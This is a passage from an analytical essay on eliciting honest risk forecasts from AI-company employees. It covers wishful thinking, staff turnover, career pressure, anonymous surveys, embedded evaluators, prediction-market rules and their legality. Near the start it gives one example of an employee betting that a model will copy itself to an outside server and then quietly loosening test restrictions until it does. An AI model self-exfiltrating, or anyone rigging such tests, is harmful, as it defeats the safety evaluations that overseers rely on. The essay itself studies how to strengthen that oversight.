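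The same shares give them a strong reason to hide an attack that has already happened. Concealment would protect $4 million of their wealth, so a $1,000 safety prize would add little to the temptation. If cancelling the release would cut the share price by 1%, an honest answer that stops it would cost this employee $100,000, so the 14 cents for a false answer would also add little to their reasons for wanting the release.

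Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts for what they lose when their advice leads to a decision they dislike. For 16 employees with holdings of this size, that would cost $1.6 million per cancelled release, and the company would need to know how much each stood to lose.

The prize matters more when the bettor is a contractor without shares, or when the bet is on a minor incident that wouldn't affect the share price. For example, an employee could spend $200 on a ticket that pays $1,000 if a model copies itself to an outside server, then quietly loosen the restrictions in a test until it does, for a profit of $800. Nobody would be harmed, and the change might pass for ordinary testing. The company could bar the people who run the tests from betting on them, but they probably know the most about what the model is likely to do.

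## Motivated reasoning and whether payment reduces it

Suppose an engineer has seen test results that would lead someone with nothing at stake to put the risk of an attack at 5%. The engineer wants the release to be safe, dwells on the encouraging results, and ends up believing the risk is 2%. Under the matching-probability rule, the engineer does best by reporting 2%, and does so. The company then has an accurate record of the engineer's belief, but its estimate of the risk is less than half what it should be.

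Motivated reasoning means sincerely reaching the conclusion one would like to be true. An engineer who reasons this way might believe a risk is 2% when it is 5%. A colleague who believes 5% but reports 2% to please a manager gives the company the same number, but a larger prize affects the two people differently. With a $1,000 prize and draws from the full range, reporting 2% when the risk is 5% costs 45 cents on average. The colleague knows about this loss, and a $100,000 prize would raise it to $45. The engineer doesn't see any loss, so a bigger prize can help only by changing how the engineer thinks about the evidence.

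### How beliefs become slanted

People can reach different conclusions from the same documents because they weigh the evidence selectively. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students a 27-page file on a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They randomly made half the students plaintiffs and half defendants, and told everyone that the other side had the same file. Before bargaining over a settlement, each student guessed how much a judge who had read the file had awarded, and earned money or course credit for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560, and among pairs given no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants'.

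Private information can't explain that gap, and because the roles were random, neither can the kind of person who chooses to sue. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this research in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. They also found self-serving judgments in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. An engineer might similarly count every attack a filter blocks as evidence of safety and dismiss every one that gets through as a bug someone will fix.

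A second motive is comfort, since expecting a disaster is unpleasant. A third is the need to justify one's own choices. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) cites a 1968 study by Knox and Inkster, which found that people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse once they had bet on it. Someone who has spent a year building a safeguard has made a much larger commitment than a bettor. Betting may also bias staff estimates, because an employee who buys an attack ticket may then find an attack more likely and carry that belief into the next survey.

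### Raising the reward for accuracy

Economists often model self-deception as a trade-off between comfort and accuracy. In the version that Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, set out to test, a person shifts their belief towards the good outcome by

*A* / (*M* + 2*λ*),

where *A* is how much they dread the bad outcome, *M* is the prize for accuracy, and *λ* is how hard they find it to deceive themselves. If *λ* is small, a prize ten times larger should cut the shift to about a tenth.

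Mayraz proposes instead that wishes influence beliefs directly, whatever the cost. For a yes-or-no event, that model becomes

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *e*^(−*ψL*),

where *p* is the probability the person would believe with nothing at stake, *q* is the one they do believe, *L* is how much worse off the event would leave them, and *ψ* is how optimistic they are by temperament. The prize for accuracy does not appear. To turn 5% into 2%, the last factor has to be about 0.39.

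The distortion from company shares, which pushes reports up, can also hide this one. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of an attack, but an employee with logarithmic utility, who owns only company shares, sincerely believes the chance is 2%. If they expect an attack to cut the share price by 61%, their best answer is 5%, which matches the evidence but not their belief.

To find out which model is closer to the truth, Mayraz had 145 Oxford students predict prices from charts. "Farmers" earned more if the price of wheat ended high, and "bakers" earned more if it ended low. Everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy. Excluding 13 students who admitted shading their answers, farmers' predictions averaged £452 higher than bakers', on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. Hedging can't explain this, since a farmer who wanted to hedge would have predicted a low price, to earn the accuracy bonus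 if the price did end low. The gap was £298 when the maximum bonus was £1, £569 when it was £2, and £645 when it was £5. The increase may be due to chance, but the results rule out the fivefold reduction that the best-known trade-off model predicted. The gap was more than twice as large for the charts that students felt least sure about.

Later work casts some doubt on this result. Engelmann and colleagues report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate it and found slight pessimism instead. Engelmann's group suggests that this is because people deceive themselves more readily about threatened losses than about possible gains.

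The first experiment used electric shocks. Sixty people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said which way it tilted. When it tilted in one direction, they had a one-in-three chance of a painful shock, whatever they answered. People identified the safe tilt correctly 72.3% of the time and the threatening one 68.6% of the time. They also stated their confidence under the matching-probability rule, and it was slanted by a similar amount. In three online experiments, the threat was a loss of money, and the gaps in accuracy were about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points.

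In the first three experiments, larger bonuses did not clearly reduce the bias. In the second, the gap was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10p and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. With larger bonuses, participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but they were no more accurate.

The fourth experiment gave participants more opportunity to improve their accuracy through effort. Its 407 participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count them. Raising the bonus from 5p to £10 improved accuracy slightly but did not significantly reduce the bias overall. The larger bonus did reduce the bias among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, but they chose whether to count, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that payment reduces wishful thinking only when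 it leads people to gather clearer evidence.

Earlier studies mostly suggest that payment does little to reduce motivated reasoning. Simmons and Massey found that bonuses of up to $50 did not correct football fans' optimism about their team, though Zimmermann found that payment can reduce self-serving memory errors. An AI developer might still expect a prize to help with a question such as whether an outside team can break a filter within a week, because an engineer can test the filter. It would help less with estimating the chance of an attack within the year, which depends on criminals the engineer can't observe.

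Identifying a pattern after a fraction of a second, as people did in these experiments, is very different from weighing months of test results, as an engineer does when judging a model. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found wishful thinking in people's predictions of what would happen but not in the probabilities they stated. The Amsterdam confidence ratings are evidence that probabilities can be slanted too, but they come from only 60 people.

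### Mortgage traders and their own homes

The prizes in these experiments were no more than about £10 or €20. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) provides evidence about larger stakes, from the homes that finance workers bought and sold before the crash of 2007–08. The sample was 400 mid-level managers from the registration list for a 2006 conference on securitisation, which turns mortgages and other loans into tradable securities. Many people later suspected that such managers had known a crash was coming and kept selling the securities anyway. If so, they should have protected themselves by selling their homes, or at least by not buying more.

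Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. In 2005, the managers bought 12.1 second homes or more expensive replacement homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. They sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. The difference in purchases between managers and analysts was the clearest statistically, and it was larger in Southern California than in New York, where the bubble was smaller.

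The managers' trades also turned out worse. By the end of 2010, trading had cost the managers about 2.7 percentage points more than it had cost the analysts, compared with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000. Among the managers, those who worked for issuers of the securities did about six points worse than those who worked for investors. The issuers' staff had strong reasons to believe the loans were good, even though they might seem the most likely to know about bad ones.

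A manager who secretly expected a crash had nothing to gain at work by buying a home at the top of the market, so the purchases are good evidence against the idea that most of these managers knew a crash was coming. They also show that having a lot of money at risk doesn't guarantee an accurate belief, since the homes cost about $760,000 on average.

Cheng and colleagues can't show why the managers were wrong, and they accept that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might also have missed the bubble. An earlier draft, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), reported that property lawyers, another well-informed group, did better than the managers, which would suggest that some warning signs were visible. But the main text of the published article does not include that comparison.

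Home purchases also reflect more than beliefs about prices. The average income of managers who bought homes was about 37% higher in 2004–06 than in 2000–03, compared with a 16% rise for analysts, and people with growing incomes often buy bigger homes. The property records don't show whether any of the managers bet against housing in other ways. They also don't show what managers thought about subprime loans in particular, since few of them were likely to be subprime borrowers. And an average over 400 people could hide a few who expected the crash.

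The study would be hard to repeat with AI staff, because no ordinary purchase loses its value specifically when a model helps an attacker. Sales of their shares would be hard to interpret, and Cheng and colleagues preferred homes to employer stock partly because loyalty affects whether people sell the stock. An Anthropic employee who sold the permitted 10% on the first day of trading may have feared an attack or wanted money for a house.

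### Which way AI staff might lean

AI staff could underestimate the risk for several reasons. Many own shares that could lose value after an attack, and many are proud of what they have built. Those who work on safeguards also see them succeed every day, although they see more of the failures than anyone else. An attack would be a loss to all of them, and in laboratory experiments, threatened losses produced wishful thinking most reliably.

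A developer can't easily correct for this by looking up how many shares each employee owns. In Mayraz's model, the distortion grows with the amount at stake. But when Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5, people reported more anxiety and their bias hardly changed. An employee with $1 million in shares might deceive themselves as much as one with $40 million.

Other motives raise risk estimates. People who took a job because they think AI is dangerous have a reason to keep believing it, since their work would matter less if they were wrong. At a company whose stated mission is to protect the world from AI, all staff have some of this motive. Some people also expect the worst to spare themselves disappointment. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, participants who said they did this tended to show less wishful thinking, though the relationship was weak.

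One person can have both kinds of motive, because they concern different questions. A developer might justify building powerful models by arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise lead the field. Its employees then have a motive to believe that AI in general is very dangerous and that their own company's next release is not. Someone could sincerely hold both beliefs, and both could be true. An employee who gives a high estimate of the danger from AI over the next decade may therefore still be influenced by wishful thinking when estimating the danger from the next release.

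The company could look for this pattern by asking its own staff and a rival's staff about both companies' models. If each side put the risk at 1% for its own model and 4% for the other's, at least one side would be wrong about which model is riskier. But each side knows more about its own safeguards, so some of the disagreement could come from better information rather than motivated reasoning.

### Who joins and who leaves

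A survey of staff can be misleading even if nobody in it deceives themselves. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and half put some risk at 5% and half at 1%, an average of 3%. Over two years, half of the worried group and a tenth of the others leave. The remaining 250 worried and 450 calm employees have an average estimate of 2.4%. The company might conclude that its safeguards had reassured people, even though nobody had changed their mind.

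Hiring can have the opposite effect. If the company replaced the 300 people who left with people who all put the risk at 5%, the average would rise to 3.2%. Departures can also raise the average, since employees who think their company is too cautious may leave for a faster one. Some researchers have publicly resigned over safety, but to work out the overall effect, a developer would need to know what everyone who left had believed, including those who left quietly for more money.

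Larger prizes can't correct for the effect of departures on the survey results, because the company offers prizes only to current employees. It could record each employee's estimates under a code that stays the same across surveys, and report separately how the answers of those who stayed have changed. It could also ask people for a final estimate as they leave. A difference between the estimates of those who left and those who stayed would not show which group was right, because those who left may have been anxious by temperament or may have seen something the others had not.

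If safety researchers give higher estimates than product engineers, the work may have changed their beliefs, or people with different beliefs may have chosen different work. Babcock and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning roles at random. A developer can rarely assign jobs that way, but it could assign a smaller task. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, people first had to give a deliberately partisan valuation of a company and then an impartial one. A developer could randomly assign employees to draft the case for or against a release, and then ask them all for an honest estimate of the risk. Any large gap between the two groups' averages would come from the task.

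### What might correct the slant

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to reduce it. Babcock and colleagues report that negotiators who learned about it expected to see it in their opponents but not in themselves.

Asking people to argue against themselves worked much better. In the same experiment, half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the judge's award. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. An engineer could similarly list the ways the safeguards might fail before giving an estimate. This costs almost nothing and doesn't require a bet. In a lawsuit, the two sides' guesses can converge, but a company that asks only for reasons to worry might push its staff's estimates too high. It would be safer to ask each person for the best reasons their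 first estimate might be too high or too low.

The company could also have employees start from a base rate, meaning how often similar releases have led to similar harm. For rare events, however, there may be too few past releases to estimate that rate precisely. Suppose 50 comparable releases had led to no attack. The chance of this would be about 36% if the risk per release were 2%, and about 8% if it were 5%. The record favours the lower figure but doesn't rule out the higher one. Employees who wanted to dismiss the record could also say, perhaps correctly, that the new model is more capable than any of the 50.

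Outside forecasters could serve as a comparison group, as the stock analysts did in the housing study. They should have technical skills similar to the staff's but no shares in the company and no part in building the model. If both groups read the same confidential file, and the staff estimate the risk at 2% while the outsiders estimate it at 5%, the company should ask the staff what they know that isn't in the file. If the outsiders lower their estimate to 3% after hearing the answer, the staff's extra knowledge probably accounts for most of the gap. The rest might come from wishful thinking by the staff, or from excessive caution by the outsiders, who will never have to defend the release. Outsiders who expect to be hired again may also have a motive to agree with the company.

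Asking people for a risk estimate before they join a project gives each of them a baseline. Suppose an engineer puts the risk from a planned model at 5% before starting work on its safeguards, and at 2% six months later. The drop could reflect what the engineer has learned, or a growing attachment to the work. If an outsider who also began at 5% reads the same six months of test results and drops only to 4%, the test results account for about one of the three percentage points. The other two could come from first-hand experience that no document captures, so the company shouldn't automatically discard them, but it knows to question them before the release.

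## Career risks, confidentiality and company rules on betting

An employee who has weighed the evidence fairly and believes the risk is 2% may still report a lower number. A high number might annoy a manager or delay a colleague's launch, and the employee may expect that to hurt their chances at the next promotion round. Unlike motivated reasoning, this understatement is deliberate, so a prize for accuracy can in principle outweigh the motive for it. But the prize would have to be huge to outweigh even a small worry about one's career.

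### The price of a small worry

Under the random-price and matching-probability rules, an employee who believes *p* and reports *r* loses *K*(*r* − *p*)²/2 on average, where *K* equals the prize if the draw can fall anywhere in the full range. Suppose the employee also expects each unit of stated risk to cost them *c* in career terms. If they care only about the average result, they choose *r* to minimise

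*K*(*r* − *p*)²/2 + *cr*.

The slope of this is *K*(*r* − *p*) + *c*, so the best report is *p* − *c*/*K*, or zero if that is negative.

If the prize *K* is $1,000 and an employee whose estimate is 2% fears that reporting it will cost them $1, then *c* is $50, because 0.02 × $50 = $1. This makes *c*/*K* five percentage points, which is more than their estimate, so they report 0. Even a feared cost of 40 cents would lead them to do so.

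If staff fear losing $1,000, about a day's pay, the prize would have to be $10 million to keep their reports within half a percentage point of their beliefs. Under the matching-probability rule, the company would then pay each person about $5 million on average. Restricting the draws to between 0 and 10% cuts the required prize to $1 million and the average payment to $52,000, or $832,000 for 16 people. Everyone who believed the risk was 2% would still report 1.5%.

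The company could reduce *c* instead. If the employee thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone will trace the answer to them, the expected cost of saying 2% falls from $1,000 to $10. A $10,000 prize with restricted draws is then as effective as the $1 million one, and the total cost falls to about $8,300. Only the ratio of *c* to *K* matters, so making exposure a hundred times less likely has the same effect as making the prize a hundred times larger, and it costs far less. Reducing *c* also helps in an unpaid survey. Most people dislike lying, which acts as a *K* even without a prize, so a smaller *c* makes them more likely to answer honestly.

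The risk to an employee's career may also rise sharply once their answer passes a threshold. Anthropic followed up only with respondents whose answers about Opus 4.6 implied high risk. If employees expect an awkward conversation for any answer above 1%, someone who believes 2% can avoid it by answering exactly 1%. With the $1,000 prize, this lowers their average winnings by 5 cents. A company that sees a cluster of answers just below such a threshold should suspect that some employees lowered their answers to avoid the conversation.

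Some employees gain from sounding alarmed, which makes *c* negative. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. A high estimate might earn respect among those colleagues, and a safety team might hope that a high estimate will bring it more staff. An employee who believes the risk is 2%, and for whom saying so is worth $1 in standing, would report 7%. These exaggerations don't cancel the understatements, because nobody can report a risk below zero. If everyone believes 2%, but half the staff fear losing $1 by saying so and half hope to gain $1, the reports are 0 and 7%, and the average is 3.5%.

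### Do staff have reason to worry?

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in autumn 2026. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, the stated reason was that they had mishandled confidential information. In a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the three argue that they followed the working norms of the time. They add that the way OpenAI handled the firings has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

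The three are not neutral witnesses, and the allegation against them concerned confidentiality, not estimates of risk, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes pessimists. But *c* is the penalty employees fear, whether or not the fear is justified. Korbak and colleagues describe staff who can no longer tell what is allowed, and such staff may well decide that it is safer to give a reassuring estimate.

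OpenAI's written commitments should reduce staff's fear of retaliation. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI has run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024, and it acknowledges employees' right to go to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the California Attorney General. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier AI company. At the time of its review, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

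Whistleblower protection is designed for people who report a violation or a specific danger, and a forecast is usually neither. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects certain staff who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who tells a survey that there is a 2% chance of a $100 million attack has probably not made a protected disclosure. Even if they had, retaliation is hard to prove when it takes the form of being passed over for promotion. A developer could state in writing that it treats survey answers as concerns raised in good faith. Staff would be safer still if managers couldn't find out who gave which answer.

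### Ways to hide an answer

Publishing only the average hides employees' answers from the public but not from whoever runs the survey. Averages can also reveal individual answers. Suppose 16 people give an average of 2%, one of them resigns, and the other 15 give the same answers again, for an average of 0.8%. The original answers add up to 32 percentage points and the later ones to 12, so the person who left must have said 20%. A developer that relies on averages to protect employees should avoid publishing them for small teams, or for successive groups that differ by one person.

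Anonymous tokens hide respondents' names from the company too. Each employee takes a sealed envelope from a box and uses the random code inside to answer once. The company knows that only employees had envelopes, but not who has which code. A cryptographic version, the blind signature, lets the company certify a code without seeing it. The other answers on the form are usually more likely to identify someone than the code is. If a survey of 16 people asks for field and seniority, several will be the only person with their combination, and a free-text comment may identify anyone whose writing colleagues recognise.

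Tokens also prevent the company from asking the one person who said 20% what they have seen. The company could let people exchange messages through their tokens, but a detailed explanation may identify the writer, particularly if only two engineers had access to the relevant test.

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people even when the company records their names. Suppose a developer asks 60 employees whether they put the risk of an attack above 5%. Each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and the rest toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Because nobody else sees the tosses, anyone who says yes can say the answer came from the second toss.

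If a share *π* of the staff really put the risk above 5%, the expected share of yes answers is

*π*/2 + 1/4.

A yes rate of 35%, or 21 people out of 60, therefore implies that *π* is 2 × (35% − 25%), or 20%.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. Its standard error is 2 × √(0.35 × 0.65/60), or about 12 percentage points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from almost nothing to above 40%. If all 60 had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been about 5 points. Getting the same precision with coin tosses would take about 340 people. That is feasible at a company with 5,300 employees, but not among the few dozen who know a model's safeguards well.

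Randomizing survey answers with coin flips only partly protects staff. Someone who puts the risk above 5% says yes 75% of the time, and someone who doesn't says yes 25% of the time. If a manager initially sees a 20% chance that an employee puts the risk above 5%, a yes from that employee should raise it to 43%. A second yes, in another survey with new coin flips, should raise it to 69%.

Randomised response also requires people to follow the coin, but an employee who isn't worried may hate to put a yes next to their name. If one in five of those assigned a yes refuse to give it, the yes rate falls from 35% to 30% and the estimated share of worried staff falls from 20% to 10%. Paying for accuracy would make this worse, because an employee who thinks an attack unlikely would lose money by giving an assigned yes. Randomised response therefore works best without a prize, and it yields only the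 share of staff whose estimates are above a threshold, not anyone's probability.

### What a payout gives away

Paying employees for their estimates can undo the anonymity that made them willing to answer. Under the quadratic scoring rule with a $1,000 maximum, an employee who estimated a 2% chance of an attack receives $999.60 if there is no attack, and one who estimated 20% receives $960. Anyone in payroll could work out each employee's estimate from the payment.

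The binarized rule hides more because everyone either wins $1,000 or gets nothing. In a year without an attack, the person who answered 20% wins 96% of the time and the person who answered 2% almost always wins, so a payment reveals very little about the recipient's answer. After an attack, their chances are 36% and about 4%. A $1,000 payment then makes it much more likely that the recipient had given a high estimate, just when managers and lawyers are looking for people who knew about the risk.

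Tokens can keep the company from seeing who won if it deposits the prize money with a third party, who pays whoever presents a winning code. The company would see only the total. But tax authorities may want to know who received the money, and the third party would then need names. Paying everyone a flat fee and combining the prizes with other payments would help, because no single line on a payslip would then correspond to an answer.

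### Evaluators as keepers of the names

The outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies in autumn 2026 are the obvious candidates to run such a survey. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Embedded evaluators can also speak directly to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and METR has already surveyed and interviewed Anthropic's staff about the pace of research.

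EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff use Anthropic's equipment and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR would therefore need to use its own machines to store the names of Anthropic employees who expect an attack, and to agree with Anthropic beforehand that the company could not redact the totals.

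OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits of their work. However, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, a condition that would be awkward for a survey and is quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

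An outsider can independently confirm that a filter fails, but can hardly confirm that an engineer believes the risk is 2%. So if a survey counted as a discussion with employees, OpenAI could keep an embarrassing average private by declining to attest to it. Apollo could still tell the public that OpenAI had declined.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A forecast before release would be most useful for those models. But Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The results of a staff survey run on the same terms would therefore reach people with authority over safety, though the public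 might never see them.

Critics told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme falls far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Much of the dispute is about access to models and internal systems, which a survey administrator hardly needs. Control over respondents' names, the wording of the questions and the publication of totals matters more.

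A ticket on an attack within 12 months of release would outlast both Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks. Someone would have to keep the records and the prize money for at least a year, and a list of names is more likely to leak the longer it exists. An administrator who used tokens would need to keep only the codes and answers.

### Staff who bet elsewhere

Employees can also bet on public prediction markets, where people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens. In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over such trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces part of the report. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff that the person had used confidential company information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or what they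 had bet on.

Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome. The Information reported that in December 2025, four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th. None of this proves that the bettors worked at OpenAI. If they did, some AI staff will bet real money on what they know when they don't have to give their names. But insiders could be nearly certain about these launches, and nobody at an AI company can be that certain about whether criminals will use a model next year.

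Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the financial incentive that his site gives people to "divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. This helps forecasters, because informed traders move the price towards the truth, but employers see it as leaking their secrets, and many changed their rules on betting during 2026.

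The new rules differ in what they forbid. OpenAI prohibits the use of confidential information for personal gain. Apple adopted a similar rule in October, which Mullan (2026), in *Apple Bans Staff Using Secrets On Prediction Markets*, says also covers contractors, relatives who live with staff, and information about other companies. Some firms go further and forbid any bet on themselves, whatever the employee knows. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* cites the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, which bars staff from any event contract "or similar instrument" connected to the company. Banks have tightened their rules as well. Cohen (2026), in *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms*, reports that Goldman Sachs banned its employees from certain markets, and by November at least half of the most important US banks limited such trades, according to Haque (2026), in *Could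 a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*

Read literally, either kind of rule could forbid a developer's own scheme. An engineer who uses confidential test results to win $1,000 from an attack ticket is using them for personal gain, and the ticket is an event contract connected to the company. The developer would have to write an exception and make it clear to staff. Otherwise, staff who have recently seen a colleague lose their job over a bet may decline to take part.

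### Would the company's own bets be legal?

In the United States, insider-trading law is probably a smaller obstacle to an internal scheme than it seems. The main rule for event contracts is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) explains that the CFTC has used the rule against people who traded on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, often their employer. The rule doesn't forbid all trading on private information, and an employee who buys a ticket from the company at its invitation is unlikely to be deceiving it.

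Employees take a legal risk if they use what they learn from the survey to bet elsewhere. Suppose the survey's average is 8% and a participant buys a similar contract on a public exchange for 3 cents. The CFTC's enforcement director has said that "trading on information you learn from work" will probably breach a duty, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Intelligize reports that in May prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had allegedly made about $1.2 million by betting on the company's unpublished search rankings. A developer couldn't avoid the problem by sending its staff to a public exchange either. Kalshi, a leading US exchange, bars anyone who has inside information about an event or any influence over it, and that would exclude the people whose forecasts the developer most wants.

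The ticket may also be a "swap" under federal law, which would be a more awkward problem. The statutory definition, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, includes contracts that pay according to an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". An attack that does over $100 million of damage seems to fit. Federal law generally lets individuals trade swaps away from a registered exchange only if they have more than $10 million invested. Some Anthropic employees might qualify if their shares count, but their junior colleagues would not. Courts disagree about how far the definition reaches. By April 2026, two federal district courts had decided that sports contracts were swaps, and two had decided that they weren't.

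State gambling laws typically apply when someone risks something of value for a prize that depends on chance. Under the random-price rule, employees spend their own money, so the scheme looks like gambling. Under the matching-probability rule or a scoring rule, they risk nothing and may win a prize, which looks more like a bonus for good work. This is another reason to prefer the matching-probability rule, although a free ticket might still count as a swap because the definition depends on what triggers the payment. Chepkova (2026) reports in *CFTC Says Prediction Markets Are Derivatives, Not Gambling* that the CFTC's position is that event contracts belong under its own rules. A company that satisfied its state's gambling regulator might therefore still have to deal with the CFTC.

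For a listed company such as Anthropic, the result of the survey may matter more than the bets. An average risk estimate of 8% could be important private information, and insiders who trade shares on such information break SEC rules. The company might have to stop everyone who knew the figure from selling. Employees who foresaw this would have a new reason to answer low, since a high average could prevent them from selling millions of dollars' worth of shares. According to Intelligize, Anthropic considered requiring all staff to sell through plans fixed in advance before it listed. Such plans would ease the problem, because a sale scheduled months earlier can't depend on the survey.

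If Anthropic told investors that the risk of an attack was remote while its employees put it at 8%, shareholders could use the survey against it after a fall in the share price, even though companies don't have to publish every opinion their staff hold. Victims of an attack could also ask a court for the individual answers. A cautious lawyer might advise managers to ask a vaguer question, or not to ask at all. If the answers were anonymous, employees would at least not have to explain in court why they kept working on a release despite putting the risk at 20%.

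## How well employees forecast when paid

Most of the evidence on how well employees forecast when given an incentive comes from companies outside the AI industry, which have run internal prediction markets since the 1990s. Employees in these markets trade tickets that pay out if, say, a product launches on time, and the organisers treat the latest price as a forecast.

### Sales at Hewlett-Packard

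Hewlett-Packard started one of the earliest such markets in 1996, with researchers from Caltech. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes twelve forecasts, nearly all of a product's monthly sales. Between 7 and 26 people traded each time. Most worked in marketing or finance, but to keep trading going, the organisers added about five people from the company's laboratories, who knew little about the product. For each forecast, the organisers divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges and issued tickets for each one. A ticket paid $1 if the result fell within its range. Traders received their first tickets and some cash free, so nobody had to risk their own money.

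Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the twelve results, and the market came closer in six. The gain was modest, since the official forecasts missed by an average of 22% and the market's by 20%. In the worst case, the company predicted sales of 1,838 units, the traders predicted 1,794, and the true figure was 1,152. A market can only combine what its traders know, and here they seem to have shared the company's mistake. The official forecast may also have been easy to beat, because managers used it to set quotas and pay.

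Chen and Plott found no sign that the market's probabilities were miscalibrated, but with twelve results they could have detected only a very large error. At Intel, a related scheme modelled partly on racetrack betting beat the official sales forecast 59% of the time, according to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*.

### Google, Ford and Firm X

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), the largest study, covers Google, Ford and a producer of basic materials that the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) calls Firm X. Google's markets were mostly about its own quarterly goals, such as finishing a product on time. Ford's were about weekly car sales and the appeal of new features, and Firm X's were about the economy, commodity prices and politics.

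| Company | Who traded | Reward | Squared error compared with in-house experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,465 employees; anyone could join | Raffle tickets for $10,000 of prizes a quarter | 27% lower |
| Ford | 902 staff from relevant departments | A raffle for several $100 gift certificates | 26% lower |
| Firm X | 57 of 58 invited staff | Recognition only | 8–9% lower |

The gains look larger in squared error than they would to a manager, because a 26% cut in squared error makes the typical miss about 14% smaller. Ford's result is impressive because its experts' forecasts guided production, but it is based on 78 forecasts, and chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The comparison at Google was weaker, since the "expert forecast" was often a product manager's attempt to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges.

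Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company, especially about deadlines. After allowing for other pricing errors, Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that traders overpriced on-time completion by about 24 percentage points. On outside news they were slightly too pessimistic. People who worked on a project, their friends, and new hires were more likely than others to bet on its success. Programmers and staff at the two biggest offices tended to bet against the optimists and earned more. Prices for good outcomes were also 3–4 points higher the day after Google's shares rose by 2%, and the effect disappeared a day later. A developer whose staff own millions of dollars in shares might therefore get a lower risk estimate by surveying them after a good day on the stock market.

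The optimism at Google had faded by the end of the two-and-a-half-year sample. Experienced traders bet against it, and people who kept losing tended to stop trading. Errors in Ford's sales markets faded too. Its markets on car features remained far too optimistic, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study only about two weeks of trading in them.

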